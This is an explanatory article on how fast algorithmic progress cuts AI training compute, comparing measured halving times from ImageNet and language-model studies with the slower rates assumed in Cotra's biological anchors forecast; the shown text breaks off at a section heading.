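# How fast algorithms cut the compute needed to train AI: measured halving times and the assumptions of the biological anchors report

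## What is a halving time for training compute, and why does a forecast need one?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single sum or product of two numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimates that training PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. As researchers find better ways to train models, the compute needed to reach any fixed level of performance falls. The halving time is how long it takes to fall by half.

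Halving times help people forecast when a given kind of AI will become affordable to build. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* is an influential attempt at such a forecast, a long draft that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Most people call the draft the biological anchors report, because Cotra used biological quantities to estimate how much compute such an AI would need.

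### The same performance for less compute

A neural network, the kind of model behind nearly all recent AI, starts out in a random state. It makes a guess, the training program compares the guess with the right answer, and a small adjustment makes similar guesses better next time. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's work for lay readers, describes the process as a massive amount of trial and error. The bill depends on how much arithmetic each try takes and on how many tries the model needs. For a model that classifies images this comes to a simple product:

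training compute = FLOP per image × images per epoch × number of epochs

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared old and new image classifiers by multiplying the number of epochs, or full passes through the training images, by the arithmetic in each epoch. One of the older classifiers was AlexNet, a 2012 network whose results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, set off the wave of interest in neural networks. When Hernandez and Brown trained it, AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. GoogLeNet, a 2014 design, reached that level in about an eleventh as many epochs. Each of its epochs took roughly 2.6 times as much arithmetic, so the total FLOP fell by a factor of 4.3.

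A researcher can use a saving like this either to match AlexNet's accuracy with less compute, or to train GoogLeNet with as much compute as AlexNet used and get a more accurate model. Hernandez and Brown found that GoogLeNet was more accurate than AlexNet at every amount of training compute they plotted.

Algorithmic progress usually means a fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Computer scientists have long judged algorithms by the operations they need, rating a sorting method, for instance, by how the number of operations grows with the length of the list. Machine learning has no clear equivalent of list length, and its accuracy scores are hard to compare. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% is much harder than going from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points. Holding performance constant and measuring compute avoids these problems. *Algorithmic Progress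 in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) defines one algorithm as twice as good as another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute.

The name is slightly misleading, because cleaner or better-chosen training data also lets a model reach a given score with less compute, and most measurements cannot separate that gain from the gain due to better algorithms. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter prefers "software progress" for this reason, but the common term has stuck and normally covers gains from data as well.

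### From halving times to annual factors

Suppose the compute needed for some fixed performance halves every T months. In a year it halves 12/T times, so the requirement shrinks by

annual factor = 2^(12/T)

If the compute requirement has shrunk by a factor F over M months, the halving time is M divided by the base-2 logarithm of F. GoogLeNet cut the requirement by a factor of 4.3 about two years after AlexNet, which gives a halving time of roughly 11 months. That figure is a poor guide to the trend because it rests on a single pair of models. Hernandez and Brown's whole series, from 2012 to 2019, gives 16 months.

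The table converts the halving times cited most often in this debate and shows how much each would cut training compute if it held for a decade.

| Halving time | Annual factor | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.83× | about 33,000× |
| 9 months | 2.52× | about 10,300× |
| 16 months | 1.68× | about 180× |
| 24 months | 1.41× | 32× |
| 36 months | 1.26× | about 10× |

Modest differences between the annual factors compound into large ones over a decade. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. After ten years, the same performance would take about 10²³ FLOP at a 36-month halving time and about 3 × 10¹⁹ at an 8-month halving time, some three thousand times less. Even halving times of 8 and 9 months lead to a threefold difference over the decade. Cutting a halving time in half squares the total gain over any given period, which is why 180× in the 16-month row becomes 33,000×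 in the 8-month row.

A halving time applies to a particular task at a particular level of performance, so a figure for recognising photographs may not hold for writing code. It also describes a steady exponential trend, whereas real savings come irregularly, when somebody publishes a better method.

### Effective compute

A FLOP in 2019 could accomplish more than a FLOP in 2012, so raw counts from different years are not directly comparable. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown did their study, compared this to inflation, since economists adjust old dollars before comparing them with new ones. Adjusting FLOP in a similar way gives effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress since some reference date. A later forecasting framework from Open Philanthropy gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may accomplish as much as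 ten with 2020 software. That tenfold gain in five years corresponds to a halving time of about 18 months.

Gains from bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms multiply. Training compute is the money spent on a run times the FLOP that a dollar buys. If a lab doubles its budget, it can buy twice as many FLOP, and if chips also halve in price, it can buy four times as many. If a better algorithm then halves the compute needed, the lab can train a model that would have taken eight times the original FLOP with the old algorithm.

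For the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000× growth in compute found by an earlier OpenAI analysis by the 25× efficiency gain in their own series of image classifiers. The product is 7.5 million. They meant it to estimate how much more compute it would have taken to reach the 2018 level by scaling up 2012 models, with more parameters and data but no better algorithms.

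They called the estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper, and both inputs are uncertain. They thought 25× was probably too low, since machine translation had progressed faster than image recognition. The 300,000× may be too high. Epoch AI later judged the growth trend behind it too aggressive, and saw signs that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it.

The multiplication also simplifies by treating a better algorithm as worth the same factor at every scale of training run. In its essay, Epoch AI draws this as two parallel lines on a graph of capability against compute, but concedes that the real lines may not be parallel. If a new design helps large runs more than small ones, some of the measured algorithmic gain depends on the extra spending.

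### The biological anchors calculation

Cotra narrowed the question of when transformative AI will arrive by estimating the year in which a project could afford the compute to train a single model, many running copies of which would together have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report gives two main reasons for thinking this estimate informative. First, compute seems the most likely bottleneck, because many successful neural-network methods had existed for decades but became competitive only once researchers had enough compute. Second, training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to reach transformative AI, so the date for that route is a soft upper bound on the date for any route.

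The calculation starts with the number of FLOP needed to train such a model with 2020 algorithms. Nobody knows this number, so Cotra estimated it from six hypotheses, or anchors, each based on a biological quantity. One is all the computation that nervous systems have performed during evolution. Another is the computation that one human brain performs from birth to age 32. A third assumes that the model has as many parameters, or adjustable values, as the human genome has bytes. The other three start from the processing power of an adult brain and differ in how much data the model must process before it becomes clear whether a change has helped.

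The anchors differ widely, with central estimates of about 10²⁸ FLOP for the lifetime anchor and about 10⁴¹ for the evolution anchor. Cotra weighted and combined the six anchors, reserving 10% of the probability for the possibility that all of them are too low. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, the resulting distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

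Practically all of that range was out of reach in 2020. Three trends then close the gap over time: algorithmic progress, cheaper hardware and higher spending. Training the model becomes affordable in the first year for which

spending × FLOP per dollar × efficiency gain since 2020 ≥ FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms

The left-hand side is effective compute, with 2020 as the reference date. Moving the efficiency gain to the right-hand side, where it shrinks the requirement each year, gives the same answer. Because the requirement is a probability distribution, the calculation gives, for each future year, the chance that effective compute has reached the requirement. That chance passes 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

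One of Karnofsky's estimates illustrates the role of the algorithmic term. In 2021 he estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest human tasks would cost roughly a million trillion dollars, more than all the wealth in the world. He also thought that laboratories might one day be able to spend a trillion dollars or more on training a large model. For the training to cost one trillion dollars, its cost would have to fall by a factor of a million, or about 20 halvings.

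Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves roughly every two and a half years. With hardware progress alone, 20 halvings would take about 50 years. Adding algorithmic progress shortens this to about 27 years if its halving time is 36 months, 22 years if it is 24 months, and between 10 and 11 years if it is 8 months. This is rough arithmetic for a single cost estimate. It lets both trends continue without limit, whereas Cotra capped them, and it doesn't account for whether anyone would have a trillion dollars to spend by then. Still, changing the algorithmic halving time from 36 months to 8 shortens the estimate by more than 15 years.

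Cotra relied heavily on Hernandez and Brown's work, which found that the compute requirement halved every 16 months, but she assumed that for a transformative model it would halve only about every two to three years. Later studies found even shorter halving times. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated 9 months for image classifiers, and in 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated about 8 months for language models. Either Cotra's assumption was much too slow, or the studies have been measuring something other than what the forecast needs.

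## What rate of algorithmic progress did the biological anchors report assume, and why?

Cotra gave each of her six anchors its own halving time, from two to three and a half years. She also gave each anchor an improvement limit, the most that algorithmic progress could ever cut its compute requirement from the 2020 level. The table shows both, next to the weights listed in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. The weights add to 90% because Cotra held back 10% in case all six anchors are too low.

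| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Halving time | Improvement limit | Median FLOP needed by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100× | 10²⁶ |
| Short horizon | 15% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100× | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000× | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000× | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Long horizon | 20% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000× | 10³⁴ |
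| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000× | 10³⁶ |

In three of the names, "horizon" means how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it has helped. At the speed people take in information, a short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, a medium horizon from about 17 minutes to 12 days, and a long horizon from 12 days to 32 years.

The medians are rough. Epoch AI gives 10³² for the short horizon and 10³⁷ for the long one, and each differs from the figure in Cotra's draft by a factor of ten. The short-horizon row is also slightly inconsistent, because a fall from 10³¹ to 3 × 10²⁹ is a 33-fold reduction and the limit is supposed to be 100-fold. A starting median of about 3 × 10³¹ would fit all the short-horizon figures, so rounding is the likely explanation.

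Two-thirds of the weight that the biological anchors report places on its anchors goes to those with a halving time of exactly two years, and the weighted average is about 28 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.34 per year, compared with 1.68 for the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured. Summaries often shorten the report's halving times to "two to three years", which leaves out the lifetime anchor, but that anchor has little weight.

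Cotra assumed less algorithmic progress for anchors that imply 2020 methods already need little compute. Her explanation, quoted in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, is that further savings should then be fewer and harder to find. The lifetime anchor is the clearest case, because it assumes that machine learning is already about as efficient as a growing child. Someone who believes that can't also believe that researchers will soon cut the compute needed for learning by a factor of 100,000. The evolution anchor leaves far more room for savings. As a result, the anchors move closer together over time, with medians that span 13 orders of magnitude in 2020 and 10 by 2100.

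The improvement limits matter as much as the rates. At a constant two-year halving time, the medium-horizon anchor would reach its thousandfold limit in 20 years, around 2040. The same arithmetic gives about 2040 for the short horizon, 2043 for the lifetime anchor, 2047 for the long horizon, 2050 for the genome anchor and 2053 for the evolution anchor. The dates would be later if progress slowed as it neared the limit. Once an anchor reached its limit, only cheaper hardware and bigger budgets could make up any remaining shortfall in compute. Cotra set a higher limit for hardware, letting the price of computation fall by a factor of about a million before it levelled off. With the same limits, a shorter halving time would bring the same total saving sooner.

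### The evidence Cotra started from

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective on the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, quotes most of Cotra's passage on algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for ImageNet. The newest image classifier they trained, EfficientNet-B0 from 2019, matched AlexNet's accuracy with about 1/44 of the training compute.

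Hernandez and Brown also presented a longer series from a different field. A mixed integer program is a planning problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send on each route. Researchers can run old and new versions of the commercial software that solves these problems on the same computer. Between 1996 and 2017, the time the best commercial packages needed for a standard set of problems halved about every 13 months.

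That rate is faster than the one on ImageNet, and it lasted three times as long. Over 21 years it compounds to a speed-up of nearly 700,000 times, more than any of Cotra's improvement limits. Integer programming is not machine learning, and a solver from 1996 may have had far more room for improvement than a neural network from 2020. But the series shows that algorithms can keep improving quickly for decades.

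The slowest figure came from Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), the only other systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress that Cotra knew of. Cotra decided against studying it in detail because most of the work predated the deep learning boom, most of it concerned tasks outside machine learning, and its results were hard to convert into a halving time for a fixed task. She relied instead on Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who knew the study and thought its results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

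The slow end of that range needs a lot of justification. In both series with a fitted trend, the compute needed halves every 16 months or less, while every halving time Cotra chose is 24 months or more. Her only evidence for such slow rates was one person's reading of a seven-year-old study of mostly different problems. The rest of the gap comes from her own arguments for expecting slower progress.

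### Why she expected slower progress

Cotra's arguments all concern how benchmarks differ from a transformative model. ImageNet classification and integer programming are narrow problems with clear scores that large groups of researchers can work directly on improving. Nobody has trained a transformative model, so nobody can measure how much compute that takes or tune a method to reduce it.

The compute needed to train a transformative model can therefore fall only indirectly, when a more efficient design for image classifiers or language models turns out to help with transformative models too. Only some improvements will carry over, so Cotra thought the requirement for a transformative model would plausibly fall more slowly than the requirement for the benchmark.

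She also thought that a transformative model might depend on progress in several partly independent areas, such as vision, language and motor control. If each of these three took a third of the training compute, halving the compute for vision alone would cut the total by only a sixth. Even eliminating it would cut the total by only a third, so halving the total would take progress in at least two areas. The argument is weaker if the areas are less independent, because a single idea could then help all three at once.

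These arguments give the direction in which to adjust the measured rates but not the size of the adjustment. Cotra wrote that she started from the measured halving times and adjusted them upward, and that there was "massive room for judgment" in whether and how far to do this. She gave no formula. Her two-year halving time is 1.5 times the measured 16 months, and the one she used for the lifetime anchor is 2.6 times as long as the measured figure. She expected many readers to change these numbers, and thought that some would reasonably adjust them downward.

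Cotra wrote that algorithmic progress was the component of her model on which she had spent the least time, and that she had done "very little research" into its trends. When she announced the draft in September 2020, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she said that she had focused mostly on the framework's structure and that the particular estimates were "very much in flux". She also published a spreadsheet so that people could enter their own estimates.

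She probably divided her time this way because her estimate of the compute requirement ranges over more than 20 orders of magnitude, which makes the choice between 16 and 24 months seem minor. But the halving time applies to every anchor in every year of the forecast, so an error in it doesn't average out.

### Breakthroughs

The halving times in the table describe only steady progress from researchers refining architectures and training methods. Cotra separately considered breakthroughs, which she defined as discoveries that make it broadly feasible to train a transformative model when doing so had been impossible or astronomically expensive.

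A halving time can't represent a change like that. Suppose a transformative model would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods. Even the largest improvement limit in the table, 100,000×, would reduce this only to 10⁵⁵ FLOP, which would still be infeasible. Such cases fall within the 10% of probability that Cotra set aside.

The calculation also leaves out part of Cotra's allowance for new methods. According to Epoch AI, she argued that the model understates the probability of transformative AI at distant dates, because by then the field will probably have found methods that don't depend on scaling up 2020 algorithms. She thought it overstates the probability at near dates, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could cause delays.

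Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, thought this kind of change would make the whole exercise irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, he expected a shift in methods that nobody could fit into a rate of algorithmic progress, much as no amount of money would have bought an aeroplane in 1900, although one was easy to build by 1920. He also argued that if current methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find better ones. Astral Codex Ten concludes that no such shift had happened by 2026, and that progress had come from compute and steady improvement instead. That is a point in favour of Cotra's framework, but not of her particular rates.

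### What early critics said about the assumption

Critics in the first two years mostly attacked other parts of the model. Those who addressed algorithmic progress usually complained that Cotra had treated a very uncertain quantity as if she knew it.

In February 2022, Matthew Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* objected that Cotra gave a probability distribution for the compute requirement but only single numbers for hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending. Her final distribution therefore leaves out her uncertainty about those three forecasts, and Barnett thought that including it would make the distribution much wider. The omission matters considerably for algorithmic progress, because over ten years a 16-month halving time cuts the compute needed about 180-fold, while a 36-month halving time cuts it about 10-fold.

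Barnett's numbers were about hardware. Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, whereas one estimate for the previous decade was about 3.5 years. Barnett thought there was about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic. He suggested similar caution about variables that depend on hardware progress, "potentially" including algorithmic progress. So, if anything, he worried that Cotra had assumed algorithms would improve too quickly. A reader replied that widening the uncertainty in these inputs would also raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030.

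Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, agreed with Barnett that the model was overconfident. He named algorithmic efficiency as one of the core variables that Cotra had fixed at a single value, and guessed that the true rate would be faster than hers. Astral Codex Ten credits him for this but points out that he had two more years of data.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's forecast was largely a consequence of assuming that computers would keep getting cheaper. Nostalgebraist mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside, telling readers to be even more wary of the results that depended on it because Cotra had spent the least time on that forecast and had based it on one paper about ImageNet classifiers. This is slightly unfair, because Christiano's range also went into her estimate. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thinks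 that Nostalgebraist put too much emphasis on hardware, and that the aside about algorithms was the more important criticism.

### What the superforecasters expected

The first forecasts compared with Cotra's assumption came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. The organisers asked by what factor training efficiency on ImageNet would have improved over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030. From the superforecasters' median answers, Hadshar calculated a halving time of 1.6 years, or about 19 months, between those dates. Cotra had assumed 2 to 3.5 years.

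This was unusual, because the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Cotra about almost everything else. They expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, while she assumed 2.5 years for both.

The forecasters' figure still implied slower progress than the measured trend. One team extrapolated the 44-fold gain and projected that efficiency would reach 382 times AlexNet's by 2024 and 9,768 times by 2030. Forecasters who reasoned like this ended up above the median, and the rest expected the trend to slow. One team noticed that OpenAI's public leaderboard for efficient models had received no submissions, which could mean that few researchers cared about the measure. Others pointed out that laboratories were concentrating on enormous models, that image classifiers might have a minimum compute requirement,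 and that such fast growth usually returns to a more ordinary rate. But some argued that a shortage of compute would push researchers towards efficiency.

Hadshar warns that the two sets of numbers are hard to compare. The superforecasters predicted progress on a single benchmark over six years, while Cotra predicted how the compute needed to train a transformative model would fall over 75 years. Cotra also used a different rate for each anchor and deliberately assumed slower progress than the benchmarks showed.

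To compare the superforecasters' estimate with Cotra's, Hadshar tried to work out how much Cotra had lengthened the halving times in her evidence. The calculation starts from a guess that the fast end of Cotra's range was 14 months before she adjusted it to 24, a factor of about 1.7. Multiplying the superforecasters' median of 1.6 years by 1.7 gives 2.72 years, with a 90% interval of 2.55 to 5.78, which puts the adjusted median inside Cotra's range. The factor is only as reliable as the 14-month guess, and the comparison treats Cotra's range as 24 to 36 months, which leaves out the lifetime anchor.

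In their written arguments, the superforecasters draw on the same ImageNet series that Cotra used, and the adjustment that reconciles the two estimates is itself an estimate of the adjustment she made. This agreement is therefore not independent support for her estimate.

With the superforecasters' median inputs from the tournament, the model's median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090, mostly because they forecast slower trends in prices and spending. Changing the halving time for algorithmic progress from 1.6 years to 2.72 did not change the results significantly. The limits on algorithmic improvement may be part of the reason. Hadshar worked from a copy of Cotra's spreadsheet, and if the limits stayed in place, the medium-horizon anchor would reach its thousandfold limit around 2036 at the faster rate and 2047 at the slower one, both decades before 2090.

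The superforecasters last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022. In December, Erdil and Besiroglu published an estimate of about 9 months for the halving time on ImageNet, the benchmark the superforecasters had been predicting.

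## How did studies of ImageNet arrive at halving times of 16 and 9 months?

Both studies used the standard version of ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs, each with one of a thousand labels. Researchers score image classifiers by top-1 accuracy, which is how often a model's best guess is right, and top-5 accuracy, which is how often the right label is among its five best guesses.

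The yearly ImageNet Challenge became computer vision's main measure of progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that AlexNet beat the competing models by about 11 percentage points in 2012, and that researchers cut the reported error rate from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. But error rates don't measure the compute used in training, and some of the later models needed five or ten times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet.

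Hernandez and Brown retrained the models themselves and counted the compute each one needed to match AlexNet. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, instead fitted a curve to the accuracy and compute of models that other people had published.

### Retraining later models to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown compared AlexNet with 15 later designs, mostly using existing code for PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. They trained the models with nearly identical settings and recorded how many epochs each took to reach AlexNet's 79.1% top-5 accuracy. For EfficientNet, they used numbers supplied by its developers.

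AlexNet needs about 0.77 billion FLOP to classify one image. Calculating how to adjust the network takes about twice that, so training on one image takes about 2.3 billion FLOP in total. Training for 90 epochs of 1.28 million images therefore takes 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. EfficientNet-B0 needs half as many FLOP per image and reached the target accuracy in 4 epochs, using 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

The table shows the models that set a new record for the least compute. The dates come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list of state-of-the-art (SOTA) efficiency results.

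| Model | Date | Epochs needed | Billion FLOP to classify an image | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
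| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-B0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet reduced training compute entirely by needing fewer epochs. ShuffleNet v1 needed three times as many epochs as GoogLeNet, but each epoch took about one-fourteenth as much compute.

The other ten designs set no record, though some are more famous than the ones that did. VGG-11 and a wide version of ResNet-50 needed more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. The ordinary ResNet-50 needed less than half of AlexNet's compute but nearly twice GoogLeNet's. These networks are good at reaching high accuracy, but the test measures only the compute needed to match AlexNet. The 44× reduction therefore comes from a series of small networks that need little compute, including MobileNet, which was designed for phones.

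Progress was also uneven. No model in the set beat GoogLeNet's record for 31 months, and then four new records came within about two years. The halving time was 23 months between GoogLeNet and MobileNet and 13 months between MobileNet and EfficientNet.

Hernandez and Brown put the gains down to five ideas:

- sparse connections, where each unit in a layer connects to only some of the units in the next
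- batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers so that training stays stable
- residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer
- automated search for good architectures
- choosing a model size that suits the target accuracy

They ran only a few experiments to separate these and relied heavily on the claims of each network's designers, who, they noted, have an incentive to emphasise novelty. They credited sparsity with at least a 4.3× gain. Batch normalisation had cut the compute needed to reach an earlier accuracy target by 14×. Multiplying these two gives 60×, which is more than the whole measured gain, so the contributions must overlap or depend on the target.

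### What the 44× depends on

Measured efficiency is most sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how much the network adjusts after each batch of images. The usual recipe held the rate constant for 30 epochs and then cut it tenfold. Many models reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, just after the cut, so the result reflected the schedule more than the model's design. Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, which often raised the measured efficiency by 2 to 4 times without meaningfully changing the models' final accuracy.

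If ShuffleNet v2 was one of the models that gained this much, its 25× would have been 6× to 12× under the old schedule, and the halving time up to mid-2018 would have been 20 to 28 months instead of 16. The smoother schedule seems fairer, since there is no reason to wait until epoch 31 to reach an easy target. But AlexNet, the baseline, kept its original stepwise schedule, so only the newer models benefited from this tuning.

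The last record, set by EfficientNet, has a similar problem. EfficientNet's training normally starts with five epochs of "warm-up", in which the learning rate rises gradually, but one of its developers reran it with a single warm-up epoch for this comparison. It then reached the target in 4 epochs, so one extra epoch would have cut the gain from 44× to about 35×.

The measured halving time also depends slightly on when AlexNet's designers stopped training it in 2012. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 epochs and gained another 0.3 points over the remaining 28. If its designers had stopped at 62, the measured gain would have been 30×, and the halving time about 17 months.

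Other choices lower the estimate. AlexNet was the only network whose designers had optimised it heavily for AlexNet-level accuracy. When Hernandez and Brown shrank a ResNet to suit this easier target, it became 2.1 times as efficient. ShuffleNet v2 and EfficientNet-B0 seemed to be about the right size, but tuning their training for the target could only have raised the measured gain. Hernandez and Brown also believed that their copy of AlexNet started from better initial values than the original, which would understate the baseline's compute. And they counted no gains from low-precision arithmetic. For these reasons, and because the measure leaves out AlexNet's own gains over earlier systems, they thought 44× was more likely too low than too high.

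The accuracy target is also somewhat uncertain. The AlexNet paper reported 83% top-5 accuracy, but the copy reached only 79%. Some researchers raised their scores by averaging a model's guesses over several crops of each photograph, and Hernandez and Brown couldn't tell whether the AlexNet team had done so.

The 16-month figure is consistent with the paper's data. A 44-fold fall in compute is 5.46 halvings, and the first and last dates in the table are 84 months apart, which gives a halving time of 15.4 months. A straight line fitted to all six records, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives 15.8 months. The only discrepancy is that one table in the paper lists the period as six years, which would imply a halving time of 13 months, while the abstract gives seven years, which matches the dates.

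### Translation, Go and Dota

Hernandez and Brown made the same kind of comparison for a harder ImageNet target and for three other tasks.

| Task | Older system | Newer system | Gain | Period | Stated halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 92.9% top-5 accuracy | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B1 | 10× | 4 years | 17 months |
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
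| English–French translation, higher target | GNMT | Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2, a team video game | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |

Each row compares only two systems, so none shows a trend as the AlexNet series does. The Go and Dota rows are the weakest, because each gain came more from one research group improving its own system than from a whole field. Hernandez and Brown warned that those rates belong to a different regime from the rates for vision and translation.

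Some of the Dota saving also came from not having to relearn the game. The original system trained for ten months while the game's rules changed about every two weeks, and the rerun trained only on the final version. OpenAI's post about the study gives the gap between the original and the rerun as three months instead of two, which would lengthen the halving time from 25 days to about 39.

Translation is better evidence, though it still rests on one invention, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A full training run of its base version took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and its developers reported that it matched Seq2Seq after about 20% of the run. Seq2Seq had taken 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which gives the factor of 61. A three-year window that includes the Transformer will show fast progress, and nobody knows how often an idea that good comes along.

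The ResNet-50 row was meant as a check on the main result. If the halving time depended heavily on the accuracy level chosen, a harder target should have given a different number, and Hernandez and Brown were surprised that 17 months was so close to 16. But this check is weaker than it looks, because the 17 months is hard to reproduce. A tenfold gain over four years gives 14 months. The list of records that OpenAI published has ResNet-50 at 17 units of compute and EfficientNet at 0.75, a ratio of 23, but it gives the gain as 10×. At least one of those numbers must be wrong. With a 23-fold gain, the halving time would be about 11 months.

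### Fitting a curve to published results

Erdil and Besiroglu objected to choosing a single accuracy level. Instead, they modeled mathematically how accuracy depends on compute, data and the year, and calculated the halving time from that model.

They started with 124 computer vision models with ImageNet results. Few papers report training compute, so they estimated it from each model's architecture, dataset size and number of training epochs. They took at most three models from any paper. They excluded re-implementations because they found the reported performance unreliable. They also excluded models that came from automated architecture search because those probably scale differently, which would rule out EfficientNet, the last point in Hernandez and Brown's series.

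Their equations build on scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's error to its training compute, size or data:

accuracy ≈ σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(data)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Compute and data are measured relative to AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. C is high when a model has plenty of compute or uses it well, and D is high when a model has plenty of data or uses it well. Because the two fractions multiply, too little data limits a model's accuracy even if its compute is unlimited.

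The fitted values are α₁ = 0.889, α_year = 0.159 and α_compute = 0.154 on the compute side, and β₁ = 1.783, β_year = 0.019 and β_data = 0.063 on the data side. For AlexNet in 2012, the predicted top-1 accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783), or 0.71 × 0.86, which is 61%. The actual accuracy was about 63%. With the same compute and data, five years of better methods would raise the prediction to 73% in 2017.

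The halving time comes from comparing two coefficients. Each year of progress adds 0.159 to C, and each doubling of compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. One year is therefore worth about 1.5 doublings of compute, which gives a halving time of

12 × ln 2 × α_compute / α_year ≈ 8 months

The published figure is slightly longer because it is a bootstrap average. Erdil and Besiroglu drew many random resamples from their dataset, refitted the curve to each and averaged the resulting halving times. The average was 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months.

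That interval corresponds to the compute needed falling by a factor of about 1.4 to 10 per year. It includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, and Epoch AI's summary of the study describes the two estimates as consistent. It also barely includes the two-year halving time that Cotra used for her most heavily weighted anchors, but not her halving times of 3 or 3.5 years.

The interval is wide mainly because 124 models are not many for fitting a curve with this many coefficients. The data coefficients were so poorly determined that about 5% of resamples gave unrealistic values, so Erdil and Besiroglu had to add a mild prior that the coefficients were near zero. They also assumed a constant rate of progress, because most of their models came from later years and the data couldn't support a more detailed assumption. They warned readers not to conclude that progress had actually been constant.

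### Better use of compute and better use of data

Unlike retraining, the equations separate two kinds of algorithmic progress. Compute-augmenting progress gets more accuracy out of each FLOP, and data-augmenting progress gets more out of each training image. In the fit, the yearly gain from data-augmenting progress (0.019) is about an eighth of the gain from compute-augmenting progress (0.159) and is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

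The coefficients alone aren't enough to tell which matters more, because the curve is not a straight line. A small improvement in data use could matter a lot for a model that is short of data. So Erdil and Besiroglu also calculated how much each factor contributed to the improvement between particular models. They changed the year, the compute and the data one at a time, in every possible order, and averaged each factor's contribution (a method from game theory called Shapley values).

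From AlexNet to ResNet-50, algorithms account for 65% of the improvement in accuracy and extra compute for 35%. About 60 of the 65 points come from compute-augmenting progress. From ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later pair, algorithms account for 25%, compute for 50% and data for 25%. Across the pairs compared, compute-augmenting progress explains 4 to 11 times as much of the improvement as data-augmenting progress. Epoch AI summarizes the overall split as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

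The nine-month figure covers only the compute-augmenting part. Adding the data side would shorten it, though not by much at ordinary levels of accuracy.

### Why the same benchmark gives two rates

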